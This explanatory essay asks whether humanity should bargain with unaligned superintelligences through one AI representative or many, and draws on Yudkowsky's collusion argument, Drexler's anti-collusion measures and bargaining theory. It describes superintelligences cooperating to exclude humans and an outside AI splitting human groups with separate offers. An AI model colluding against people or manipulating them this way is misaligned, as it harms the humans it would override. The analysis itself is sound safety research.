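# One AI representative for humanity or many in bargaining among superintelligences

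## What is being asked, and where the question comes from

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether the world will end up with one dominant superintelligence or several. Many who expect several also expect them to bargain instead of fighting, by trading, dividing resources and signing agreements. Humans would then live under agreements they had no part in making and perhaps could not understand.

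One proposed remedy is for humans to negotiate through representatives, which are AI systems that act for some or all humans and are aligned to them, meaning that they reliably pursue what those humans want. They would bargain with outside superintelligences, which are aligned to no human group. The remedy leaves open whether humanity should send a single representative or whether each nation, firm or other group should send its own. With a single representative, outsiders could not play representatives off against each other, but having many would avoid leaving everyone's fate to one system.

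### Why humans might have no seat

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known statement of the worry in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long post on the forum LessWrong that lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In item 34, he says that a world of 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, has an obvious equilibrium in which the 20 "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

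Systems with different goals can still have reason to cooperate. Suppose two systems each want to fill the universe with a different product. A war might destroy both and would waste resources that either could have used, so each would rather divide the universe, or even toss a coin for all of it, than fight. They have nothing to agree on only when every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Humans would also rather settle than fight, so their exclusion from the bargaining needs a further reason.

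Yudkowsky's reason in item 34 is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. An agreement is worth making only if each side has reason to think the other will keep it, and superintelligences could get that assurance by analysing each other's code. In item 35's example, one AI system designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs on behalf of humans, but each secretly wants something its makers never intended. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. The offer would tempt only a checker that can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky says minds of human-level intelligence cannot do.

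A superintelligence would also have difficulty checking a human's promises, because it cannot inspect her mind the way it might inspect another AI's code. For example, a group of superintelligences might agree not to use certain weapons against any party that can read their code and has verifiably made the same pledge. An aligned superintelligence could qualify for this protection, but no human could, even though the pact does not mention humans.

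A simpler version of the argument doesn't require the parties to read each other's code. Some writers on alignment hold that strong parties shut out weak ones, even when the strong parties hate each other, because the strong communicate with one another faster and in finer detail. They hold many meetings of their own between two meetings with a weak party. Each gives them a chance to protect their interests, learn what the weak party has offered elsewhere and outbid it. One account gives the example of a tribe caught between two industrial nations. On this view, the strong parties also don't gain by including the weak one. One of them might be able to teach humans how to verify agreements, but adding a signatory means giving up another share of the gains.

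A better negotiator could fix the slowness and the inability to read code. The reluctance to give up another share is harder to overcome, and a newcomer can do so only by bringing something valuable or by being able to cause trouble.

Nobody has proved that superintelligences would settle in this way. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky by the blogger Bayesian Investor, places the likely outcome between Yudkowsky's view and the Foresight Institute's. The institute's book *Gaming the Future* expects diverse AI systems to check each other much as the parts of the American government do. The blogger sees several obstacles to agreements among AI systems. Explicit formulas may not capture their values, and one system may deceive another about which code it is running. Systems near human level may also be poor at modelling each other, because developers will probably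 give that skill less weight than evolution did in humans. Humans might therefore keep some negotiating power for a time. The blogger admits to being nervous about these guesses, but they bear on timing, because representatives would find it easier to enter before the outsiders have settled terms among themselves.

### From lawyers to representatives

Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, pressed Yudkowsky on the point in an exchange on Twitter. He asked for the strongest arguments against a future in which many AI systems, or humans empowered by them, balance each other's power and so keep the law enforceable. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences able to trust one another would form a balance of power that excluded humans. D'Angelo replied that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other repeatedly, far more than the citizens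 they represent do. One could argue on the same grounds, he said, that lawyers will collude against their clients, yet the legal system mostly works.

Yudkowsky replied that even all lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they would not want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, and said that the alignment problem is to build at least one AI system that would not want to exterminate everyone even if it could. Without such a system, he argued, a coalition of AI systems has no reason of its own to protect people.

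Even on that reply, a party's membership of the expert class does not settle whose side it takes. Representation rests on this idea, that a specialist can follow the proceedings, know the other specialists well, and still work for somebody who can do neither. D'Angelo's example also raises the first objection to the idea, which is that the specialists have more in common with each other than with their clients. The example also makes representation look more reliable than it might be among superintelligences. Judges, professional bodies and police oversee lawyers, and a client can usually dismiss one. A representative among superintelligences might answer to no court, so its loyalty would depend almost entirely on how its makers built it.

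For superintelligences, the proposal is to send AI systems that can read the others' code, open their own code to inspection and bargain at the others' pace, while wanting what their principals want. A principal is the person, group or institution that a representative acts for. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose work the blogger Bayesian Investor discusses, responds differently to the threat of exclusion. He would try to prevent AI systems from colluding, by having diverse critics check each system's answers, running systems without memory of earlier tasks and giving each only the information its task requires. Bayesian Investor estimates a 50 per cent chance that such measures would provide enough time to find a more stable solution. The proposal for representation assumes instead that AI systems will make deals and that humans need a loyal representative taking part.

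The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can build a superintelligent system that is aligned to them. Yudkowsky denies that they can do so at the first attempt, because he thinks a system that wants exactly what humans want is far too complicated to get right, and one that accepts human correction runs counter to general intelligence. The second is that the representative is strong enough for the other superintelligences to take notice of it. A loyal negotiator with nothing to offer and no means of resistance would understand a deal that excluded the people it represented, but could do little about it. If either assumption is false, representation fails however many representatives there are, so the choice between one and many matters only if both hold.

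### The terms of a bargain

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can all do better with an agreement than without one, but prefer different agreements and can each refuse. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In Bayesian Investor's summary of Yudkowsky's view, each AGI in a deal must get at least as much of what it values as it could have got through conflict or competition. The surplus is what an agreement creates beyond the sum of the disagreement points.

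Suppose humanity's representative and an outside superintelligence could have 100 units of energy between them if they coordinated their projects. Without an agreement, the human side would have 20 units and the outsider 50, so the surplus from agreeing is 100 − (20 + 50) = 30 units. Each side will refuse any division that leaves it with less than it would have without an agreement. If they split the surplus equally, the human side ends up with 35 units and the outsider with 65.

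Now suppose the outsider gains the power to leave the humans with nothing if talks fail, without gaining or losing anything itself. The disagreement point becomes 0 for the humans and 50 for the outsider. The surplus rises to 50 units, but an equal split of it gives the humans only 25. They get 10 units fewer than before, even though agreement now creates more, because they would have nothing without a deal. If the outsider could secure all 100 units alone, there would be no surplus and no reason to negotiate.

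In that last case, the strong gain nothing by adding a signatory. Yudkowsky's argument from code concerns a different failure, in which the 30 units of surplus exist but neither side can trust the other to deliver its part. If a representative and the outsider can read each other's code, that might make trust possible. But the representative cannot create a surplus where none exists unless it brings resources or abilities that the outsider lacks.

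A representative also needs a mandate, which sets out what it should seek, what it may concede and what it may sign. In the example, its principal might tell it to ask for 40 units, to accept no fewer than 30 and to sign nothing that restricts human reproduction. A mandate can be stricter than the disagreement point. This representative would turn down 25 units, even though its principal would have only 20 without a deal.

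### What "one" and "many" can count

The usual vocabulary for numbers of people and AI systems comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they name each arrangement by two numbers, with the humans first. Applied to bargaining, their four kinds look like this:

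| Kind of delegation | Example in bargaining |
|---|---|
| Single/single | One government sends one representative |
| Single/multi | One government sends several representatives |
| Multi/single | Several governments share one representative |
| Multi/multi | Several governments send several representatives |

The number of stakeholders can be hard to determine. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough in its aims for an AI system to treat it as one person. They say that when a real institution meets that test is an open research question. Humanity as a whole clearly does not meet it today, so one representative for everybody would be a case of multi/single delegation. They also say that the meaning of alignment is much less clear with several stakeholders than with one. When there are several AI systems, alignment could mean either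 that each system serves its own stakeholder or that the systems together produce what the stakeholders want. Rival representatives could meet the first definition but not the second if each served its own nation faithfully but their combined deals left every nation worse off.

Bargaining depends on how many principals (the people or groups being represented) there are, how many AI systems negotiate for them, what instructions those systems follow, and whose consent makes a deal binding. "One or many" can therefore refer to principals, AI systems, mandates or signatures.

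Suppose six states, the principals, negotiate with an outside superintelligence over the use of Earth's orbits. Four agree on common instructions and the other two each write their own, so there are three mandates. The four run one AI system, and the other two share a second that carries both of their mandates. All six have promised to accept no deal until their joint council signs it, so the group has one signature.

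In Critch and Krueger's scheme this is multi/multi delegation, and it would remain so if the states dissolved the council and each signed for itself. That change would make a large difference to the outside superintelligence, because it could then offer one state a separate deal, an agreement made without the other human groups. If the states instead kept the council and replaced their two AI systems with one, the outsider would still need the same single signature, but a fault in that one system could damage all six states at once.

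An argument that holds for one of these counts may therefore fail for another. The danger of a defective machine is a reason to have more than one AI system, but not a reason to let each state sign alone. The danger of separate deals is a reason to require a joint signature, which states can give without agreeing on everything they want.

Many AI representatives that share a flaw give about as much protection against it as one does. The blogger Bayesian Investor considers a world in which people build a vast number of AI systems, each with roughly human values and its own random mistakes. If the mistakes were independent and the systems had equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out and the consensus would match what humans want. But the blogger calls it wildly optimistic to expect mostly uncorrelated mistakes.

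### Humanity as a single player

Formal models of conflict between humans and AI often treat humanity as one player, so the question of how many representatives it should have doesn't arise. Salib and Goldstein do this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which argues that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits would make violent conflict less likely. Their basic model has two players, "humans" and "AIs", and each either attacks the other or leaves it alone. If both hold back, each receives 3,000 units of value; if both attack, each receives 1,000. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had held back.

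Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that having only two players is a simplification, borrowed from older models that treat whole nation-states as single actors. They think it may not even be a simplification for the AI side, because many copies of a system with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. They justify treating humans as one player by pointing to law. A company that wants to shut down a misaligned system can count on police, courts and government to back its decision, so the system has reason to treat all of them as opponents. They also limit the model to moderately powerful AI systems, and accept that much stronger ones might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

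Critics of the model object that the first truly advanced AI would deal with particular laboratories, companies, states and international bodies, each with its own incentives and constraints, rather than with a unified humanity. Treating humans as one player may do little harm in a model of war, since an attack on all humans gives them a common interest in defence. In a model of bargaining, it assumes that human groups have already solved the problem of acting together, which is the problem at issue. It leaves out the possibility that one state accepts an offer that ruins another.

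Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after one party learns to delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, other parties will have incentives to acquire it, share control of it or copy its capabilities. Outsiders will want a say because so much depends on the system. Its creators may quarrel over its use or sell copies of it, and competing research groups may reproduce it. If the thesis is right, the world will have many representatives by default. Having a single representative would require human groups to coordinate before the bargaining begins, which they may find hard to do.

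## Whether a group gains by sending more bargainers

If the world has many representatives by default, human groups need to know whether having more of them would strengthen or weaken their position in a bargain. In bargaining theory, either can happen. Under some rules, ten representatives win several times what one could. In other settings, an outside superintelligence doesn't need any particular one of the ten, so together they win less than a single representative would.

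### The Nash solution

Economists often predict the result of a bargain with the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Kıbrıs (2008), in a survey of cooperative bargaining theory, traces the whole field to Nash's paper of 1950. The method is to take each party's gain over its disagreement point, multiply the gains together, and choose the possible agreement that makes the product largest. If party i receives xᵢ under an agreement and dᵢ without one, the solution maximises

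(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ).

In the earlier energy example, an equal split of the 30-unit surplus gives humanity's representative and the outsider a gain of 15 each, and the product of their gains is 225. If the outsider took 20 units and left 10, the product would be only 200.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. First, the parties never settle for an agreement when another would be better for all of them. Second, parties in identical positions get identical gains. Third, the result doesn't depend on the scale each party uses to measure its gains. Fourth, the result stays the same if some agreements the parties wouldn't have chosen become impossible.

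Suppose n parties divide a total of 1, and nobody gets anything unless all agree. If two of them hold unequal shares, a and b, giving each the average would raise the product of their shares from ab to ((a + b)/2)², an increase of ((a − b)/2)². The other shares would stay the same, so the product of all n shares would rise too. An unequal division therefore cannot maximize this product, so each party gets 1/n.

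### The joint-bargaining paradox

Three such parties get 1/3 each, so any two get 2/3 between them. If two of them merge and send one bargainer, only two parties remain, and the merged pair gets 1/2, or 1/4 for each member. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose by joining forces in this way. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that the members of a coalition do not gain by forming it in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everybody agrees.

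Suppose that humanity does get a seat beside Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences and that all 21 parties must agree. With one representative, humanity gets 1/21 of the total, a little under 5 per cent. If it sends ten representatives and nothing else about humanity changes, there are 30 parties and humanity gets 10/30, or a third.

The outsiders can do the same. If each of them also splits into ten, there are 210 parties and humanity's ten seats give it 10/210, or 1/21 again. If they split and humanity does not, its share falls to 1/201. Every party does better with more seats whatever the others do, so a rule that rewards headcount gives all of them a reason to copy themselves without limit. Their shares would end up where they started, but far more parties would have to sign the agreement.

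Outsiders would have good reason to refuse such a rule. Nine extra human representatives bring no new resources, yet they would cut each outsider's share from 1/21 to 1/30, a loss of 30 per cent. The outsiders could also question whether the extra seats carry real vetoes. If one principal controls all ten representatives and gives them the same mandate, none will hold out against a deal that the other nine accept, so their ten vetoes amount to one.

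Ten representatives of ten nations are harder to dismiss, because each nation can refuse for its own reasons. They would lose heavily by merging if each could block the whole agreement, but the model assumes that they can. Hart, in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining*, notes that the simple extension of Nash's theory to many parties allows only unanimous agreement or complete disagreement, and leaves out agreements among only some of them.

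Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, allow those smaller agreements again. Their solution still maximises the product of gains over individual disagreement points, but a coalition's members will not accept less than the coalition could get on its own. Suppose the 20 outsiders could secure 0.98 of the total by shutting humanity out. They would then reject any division that gave them less. Humanity would get 0.02 whether it had one representative or ten, so extra seats would not help against that kind of threat.

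### Rules that discount headcount

One explanation of the Harsanyi paradox is that merging parties give up their separate "rights to talk" and keep only one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) takes this explanation from Chae and Heidhues and defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In its model, the members of each group first agree on a proposal. A random draw then picks one group's proposal, and the other groups accept or reject it. If every group has the same chance in the draw, the members of a large group have fewer chances to propose between them than they would have separately, but they lose nothing by joining if a group's chance is proportional to its size.

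He tests the change on a three-person economy in which two people may bargain as a pair but cannot share all their information. Each of the two expects about 1.135 units if they bargain separately. If they bargain as a pair with an equal chance in the draw, each expects 1.125, so joining hurts them slightly. If the pair's chance is proportional to its size, each expects 1.167 and the paradox disappears, at least in this example.

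The Nash solution can reward size in the same way if each party's gain carries an exponent, or weight. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, credit this weighted form to Ehud Kalai's 1977 work. If a merged pair has a weight of 2 and its opponent a weight of 1, their respective shares x and y maximise x²y, which is largest at x = 2/3, the same total the two would have got separately. A party with weight 2 does as well as two identical parties with weight 1, so a larger weight has the same effect as extra seats.

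Chae and Heidhues instead treat each group as one unit. In Bergantiños and colleagues' version of the rule, each member's weight is 1 divided by the size of its group, so every group's weights add up to 1. If humanity's ten representatives form one group among 21, each gets 1/210 and humanity gets 1/21, the same as it would get with one representative. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five other methods of dividing gains among groups give the same result as this rule in pure bargaining.

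Most of the five build on a method the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977. Owen imagines the parties arriving one at a time in random order, with the members of any union arriving together, and gives each party the average of what it adds on arrival. If A and B form a union and C stands alone, the possible orders are ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. Suppose the bargain is worth nothing until all three have joined, so the last to arrive adds all the value. C comes last in two of the four orders and gets 1/2, while A and B each come last in one and get 1/4. Without the union there would be six orders, and each party would come last in two and get 1/3. Owen's method without unions gives the Shapley value, a standard measure of what each party contributes.

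Bargaining rules can also fall between counting each member and counting each group once. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) use general properties such as consistency to derive a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c raised to a constant power α. If α is 0, size makes no difference, and if α is 1, power is proportional to the number of members. If shares are proportional to power, a human group of ten facing 20 single outsiders would get 1/21 when α is 0, about 14 per cent when α is one half, and a third when α is 1. A party gains by adding members whenever α is above 0.

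These rules would restrain superintelligences only if the parties had reason to follow them. Treating groups as units removes the gain from copying, but only after someone has decided which representatives form a group. Ten human representatives who successfully claimed to be ten groups would be back at a third. Weighting by size raises a similar dispute, because humans would want to count people and an outsider that can copy itself would want to count running systems. Vidal-Puga cites the economist Ken Binmore's view that bargaining power comes from the strategic advantages that circumstances give each party. On that view, a weight has to reflect something a party can provide or withhold.

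### Splitting a fixed weight

Even if the parties agree on a weight that nobody can copy, such as each one's share of the physical resources for a project, a party might divide its weight between two representatives. Researchers have studied this in weighted voting, where a proposal passes if its supporters' combined weight reaches a quota. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) credits Yoram Bachrach and Edith Elkind with examining such splits in 2008. The four later published a joint paper, *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014).

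They measure power mainly with the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to voting. In each possible ordering of the voters, the pivotal voter is the one whose weight brings the running total up to the quota. A voter's power is the fraction of orderings in which it is pivotal. With three voters of weight 2, each has a power of 1/3. If one of them splits into two voters of weight 1, the combined power of those two rises to 1/2 with a quota of 6, stays at 1/3 with a quota of 4, and falls to 1/6 with a quota of 5.

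The paper also gives limits on these effects. In a game with n voters, splitting in two can multiply a voter's power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2, but can divide it by as much as (n + 1)/2, which grows with n. The limits are similar under the Banzhaf index, a rival measure that counts combinations of voters instead of orders. By that measure, a split can at most double a voter's power and always leaves at least 1/n of it, though Bachrach and his co-authors do not know whether so large a loss can occur.

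In a council of 21 parties with 2 votes each, humanity starts with a power of 1/21. If the quota is 42, every vote is necessary, and humanity raises its power to 1/11 by giving one vote each to two representatives. If the quota is 41, the same split reduces its power to 1/231. Before the split, reaching 41 votes required all 21 parties. Afterwards, the other parties need only one of humanity's two representatives, so neither is essential.

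Splitting into more pieces does not remove the limit on gains. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that even if several large voters each split as often as they like, their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the total weight. Bachrach and his co-authors prove that finding a split that helps is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, although they have a fast method for modest whole-number weights. This difficulty would be a weak defence against a superintelligence in a council of 21.

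### Substitutes and complements

Labour economists have studied the same problem by asking whether two kinds of worker should form one union or two. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, model a firm that must reach agreement with two groups of workers, who choose beforehand whether to organise together. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements. This model is more relevant to human representatives than the headcount models are, because in it the value of having more bargainers depends on what the other side needs.

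In this version, an outside superintelligence replaces the firm and two human groups replace the workers. The outsider earns 1 if both groups cooperate, v if only one does, and nothing if neither does. When the groups bargain separately, each negotiates over its marginal contribution, 1 − v, which is what the outsider would lose if only that group refused. If each group splits this amount equally with the outsider, it gets (1 − v)/2, and the two groups together get 1 − v. If a joint bargainer withheld both groups' cooperation, the outsider would lose the whole 1, so an equal split gives the joint bargainer 1/2.

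Suppose one group alone yields 0.8. The groups are then close substitutes, because the outsider loses only 0.2 if either refuses. Each group gets 0.1, for a total of 0.2, whereas a joint bargainer would get 0.5. If one group alone yields only 0.2, the groups are complements. The outsider now loses 0.8 if either refuses, so each group gets 0.4, for a total of 0.8, and merging would reduce this to 0.5. Separate groups do better in this case because most of the value depends on both of them, and each bargains for a share of it.

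These figures use a method that Ide (2024) applies to suppliers bargaining with a retailer in *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes*. The method assumes that while one pair negotiates, both sides treat the other agreement as settled. Ide acknowledges that this assumption may not suit strong complements. In this example, if talks with one group failed, the outsider would still owe the other group 0.4 for cooperation that was now worth 0.2.

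The Shapley value avoids that difficulty. Inderst and Wey (2003) describe a procedure of one-to-one negotiations that produces it in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*. In this example, the two separate groups get (2 − v)/3 between them. Bargaining separately helps or hurts them in the same cases as before, but the gain or loss is smaller.

| Outsider's earnings with one group alone | Separate groups, other deal taken as settled | Separate groups, Shapley value | Joint bargainer |
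|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (substitutes) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (complements) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the joint-bargaining paradox. When the outsider can earn nothing without both groups, the Shapley value gives the two groups a combined 2/3 if they bargain separately and 1/2 if they bargain as one, as in Harsanyi's case. Pure bargaining is the extreme case of complements, in which everyone needs everyone else. The advantage of ten seats over one therefore depends on outsiders needing all ten.

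The order of talks can sharpen the difference. Wey and Aghadadashli study a firm that bargains with two unions in turn. If the unions are perfect substitutes, the first to settle has the advantage and the second is shut out. If they are perfect complements, the second does better, because the firm has already settled with the first and still needs the second. Human groups would therefore hurry to sign if they were substitutes and prefer to wait if they were complements.

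### Other parties can reverse the result

Whether two groups are substitutes also depends on who else is available. Suppose the outsider needs any two sites for a project. If only groups A and B have sites, the outsider needs both, so they are perfect complements. If a third party, C, has already agreed to supply one, the outsider needs only one more, so A and B are perfect substitutes. They then get nothing by bargaining separately, though a joint bargainer for the two would still get half.

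Ide shows that this can happen in retail, where two products that are complements for shoppers can become substitutes for a shop that stocks a third. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a general condition for the Shapley value and related values. Two parties gain by merging when the presence of others makes them less complementary to each other, and lose when it makes them more complementary.

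Hospital mergers provide some evidence from real bargaining. Ide cites two studies of mergers between American hospitals in different markets. Lewis and Pflum found that independent hospitals acquired by systems from outside their market raised prices to insurers by 17 per cent. Dafny and colleagues found rises of 7 to 9 per cent after mergers across markets within a state. Such hospitals look like complements for an insurer that wants broad coverage, so the two-group model predicts that merging would lower prices. Ide explains the rises by arguing that the other hospitals in an insurer's network can turn the merging hospitals into substitutes. Lewis and Pflum think the merged hospitals simply bargained more skilfully. The price rises alone don't show which explanation is right.

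After a 1998 merger in North Carolina, two insurers paid the merged sellers much more, one paid the same and one paid notably less. Ide treats this as only suggestive because the study gave few details about the insurers. If the explanation is right, though, the same bloc of human groups could gain against one outside superintelligence and lose against another that had different alternatives.

### What the model takes for granted

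The joint bargainer's 0.5 rests on the assumption that the outsider loses both groups if talks fail. Ide defends this assumption for large suppliers with examples such as the Belgian supermarket Delhaize, which had to stop stocking nearly 300 Unilever products when the two companies failed to agree in 2009. Human groups would need an equally firm commitment. A joint representative whose principals could still sign alone would have little more leverage than the groups had separately. Ten representatives bound to accept or refuse together would have the same leverage as one, because leverage in the model depends on who can refuse, not on how many AI systems negotiate.

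The model also assumes constant bargaining skill and a single buyer. A joint representative might negotiate better or worse than the ones it replaced, and several outsiders competing for human cooperation might offer more to groups that are substitutes. Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* finds that two sellers can gain by bargaining together even when they sell in independent markets, where the simple model predicts no effect. Its main example is cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in two separate areas.

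An outsider may also be able to make the groups more replaceable. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) shows that a seller able to serve every buyer may still gain by committing to leave one out, as long as it keeps open which one. The results apply equally to a buyer facing several sellers. An outside superintelligence that could use ten human groups might announce that it would deal with only nine, and each group would then have to compete to avoid being left out. The tactic works only if the outsider can do without one of the groups, so it fails against groups that are perfect complements.

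Complements can lose their advantage through delay. *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) models a buyer that negotiates with a group of agents one after another, as an entrepreneur might when seeking approval from several officials. When the buyer is willing to pay a great deal, giving the agents more bargaining power causes delay and leaves them worse off. If the problem is severe enough, they would prefer to give the buyer much of that power. The 0.8 that separate groups win as complements therefore depends on everybody settling promptly.

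Finally, the model assumes that both groups get nothing without a deal and that the outsider cannot make their position worse. It leaves out both force and offers to one group that harm those who do not sign.

### What human groups could offer or withhold

Human groups might bring computing power, territory, consent and restraint to such a bargain. None of these is always a substitute or always a complement.

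Computing power is the closest to an ordinary commodity. If an outsider needs ten data centres and twelve groups own one each, it can do without any single group, so in the model separate bargainers get nothing. A joint bargainer could withhold all twelve and claim half the value. The groups become complements when each controls a different stage of production. If one designs the chips, another makes them and a third supplies the electricity, any of the three can stop the work by refusing. Even then, their advantage would last only until the outsider could do one of those stages itself.

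Whether owners of territory gain by bargaining separately depends on how specific the outsider's needs are. Many deserts could hold solar panels, so their owners would compete. A cable across six countries needs permission from each, so they would earn more by bargaining separately unless another route existed. Each country might also get more for its permission if the law required a legislature to ratify it. Sethi and Yoo find in *Group bargaining* that a group's total share rises with its own ratification threshold and does not depend on its size.

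An outsider may seek consent because it wants one government to recognise its property and contracts. Many states could do that, so the outsider would choose whichever asked for least. It may instead want assurance that no state will ever contest its claims, which requires every state's consent. Human groups would benefit from making outsiders seek consent from every state, but to do so they would have to agree not to grant recognition separately.

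Restraint means a promise not to attack, sabotage or build a rival. If any one group could wreck a project alone, the outsider needs a promise from every group, so the groups are complements and, in the model, do better bargaining separately. If the groups could stop the project only by all resisting together, a promise from one makes it safe, so they are substitutes and need to bargain as one.

Payment for restraint also gives each group a reason to keep its means of sabotage and gives others a reason to acquire them. The outsider might compare the total payment with the cost of disarming everyone. Suppose the groups are complements, v is 0.2, and disarming them would cost the outsider 0.6. Paying a joint representative who asked for 0.5 would cost less than disarming the groups. If separate representatives asked for a total of 0.8, disarming the groups would cost less, unless the representatives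 could agree among themselves to ask for less.

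## How separate offers can turn human groups against each other

An outside superintelligence can offer one human group, such as a nation, terms that leave another worse off, and so get an agreement that the two would have refused if they had decided together. This tactic is usually called divide and conquer.

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that the maxim covers several related tactics that work in different ways. They study these tactics in two standard games. In a stag hunt, the players do best if they all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does badly, so a player who doubts the others plays safe. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain for a while by betraying the others. Posner and colleagues then add an outsider who would lose if the players cooperated. The outsider can sabotage their communication, bribe some of them or impose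 penalties. Divide and rule therefore means that one party deliberately exploits or creates obstacles to cooperation among several others because their cooperation would harm it.

A separate deal with one group can leave another group worse off than if there had been no deal. Suppose an outsider wins over one country by promising it water from a river it shares with a second country. The second country, which held out, loses water through a deal it never signed and ends up below its disagreement point. Ordinary competition doesn't cause this harm. When the owners of two deserts compete to host an outsider's solar panels, the loser misses a sale but is no worse off than if the outsider had never asked.

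Divide and rule can also do good. Competition authorities use it when they promise leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and the public gains when the cartel breaks up. Posner and colleagues ask when the tactic raises social welfare and when it lowers it. The worrying cases for human groups are those in which they lose more than the outsider gains.

### An agreement that three groups would refuse together

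Suppose an outside superintelligence wants to put mirrors in orbit that would divert sunlight away from Earth, and needs any two of three human groups to sign an agreement allowing it. The agreement is worth 25 units to the outsider and would leave each group 10 units worse off, whether or not that group signs. A single representative for all three would refuse, because the groups would need 30 units in compensation and the outsider would offer at most 25.

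If each group has its own representative, the outsider can offer 10.5 units each to the first two groups, payable on signature, and nothing to the third. The first group's choices then look like this:

| What the other two groups do | First group signs | First group refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signs | +10.5 | 0 |
| One signs | +0.5 | 0 |
| Both sign | +0.5 | −10 |

Signing is better in every row. The second group has the same choices, so both sign. The outsider pays 21 units and keeps 4, while the third group loses 10 and gets nothing. Together, the three groups are 9 units worse off.

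Each representative served its own group faithfully. The first two got their groups more than refusing would have, and the third could not stop the agreement. More intelligent or better aligned representatives would also have signed, as long as each cared only about its own group.

The outsider may be able to pay much less. Suppose it offers all three groups 0.1 units each. If a group expects the other two to sign, its own signature makes no difference to the agreement and earns it 0.1 units, so it signs. All three signing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no group gains by changing its choice alone. Each group loses 9.9 units, and the outsider pays only 0.3 in total. In the other kind of equilibrium, one group signs and keeps its 0.1 units, the other two refuse, and the agreement fails. The outsider can't be sure which equilibrium will occur.

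The outsider can remove that uncertainty by approaching the groups publicly in turn and making each a single final offer. If the first group refuses, the outsider can still pay the other two slightly over 10 units each, since the agreement is worth 25. The first group would then lose 10 units and be paid nothing, so it does better to sign for 0.1. The second group faces the same problem, because if it refuses, the outsider will pay the third slightly over 10 units for the last signature, so it also signs for 0.1. The outsider gets its agreement for 0.2 units without asking the third group, and the three groups together lose 29.8.

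All of this depends on the outsider needing only two of the three signatures. If it needed all three, the groups would be complements, and the outsider would give up because it would have to pay more than 30 units in total.

### Contracts that harm people who don't sign

Economists worked out this logic while debating exclusive contracts, in which a buyer promises to deal with only one seller. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) describes how Chicago School scholars argued that such restrictions mostly made business more efficient. A natural defence of that view is that buyers would not sign a contract that harmed them unless the seller fully compensated them.

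Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley gave a reason to doubt this in *Naked Exclusion* (1991). Suppose a new seller would charge less than the existing one but needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If the existing seller signs enough buyers to exclusive contracts, the new seller stays out and every buyer pays the higher price, including those who didn't sign. A buyer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the existing seller can get everyone's signature for very little. The three human groups face the same problem when the outsider offers each of them 0.1 units.

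Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) gives a more general account, in which one party makes deals with many others and each deal also affects people outside it. If deals harm those who stay out, the party can obtain more deals than would be best for everyone combined. If deals benefit those who stay out, it obtains too few, because each group would rather let the others take part. An outsider bargaining separately with human groups might therefore get consent too easily for a project that harms them, yet struggle to get contributions to a shared defence against asteroids. A representative with authority over all the groups would count every group's gains and losses in both cases.

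A deal can also harm those left out by taking away an ally. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) studies a defendant facing several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. Suppose two plaintiffs each have a claim worth 10 units, and a trial costs 12 whether one or both of them sue. Suing together would leave them with 4 units each, but either would lose 2 by suing alone. The defendant offers one plaintiff slightly over 4 units and the other almost nothing. The first does better by accepting, whether or not the second does. The second then has no one to share the trial costs with, so it accepts too. The defendant pays about 4 units to settle two claims that were jointly worth 8 after trial costs.

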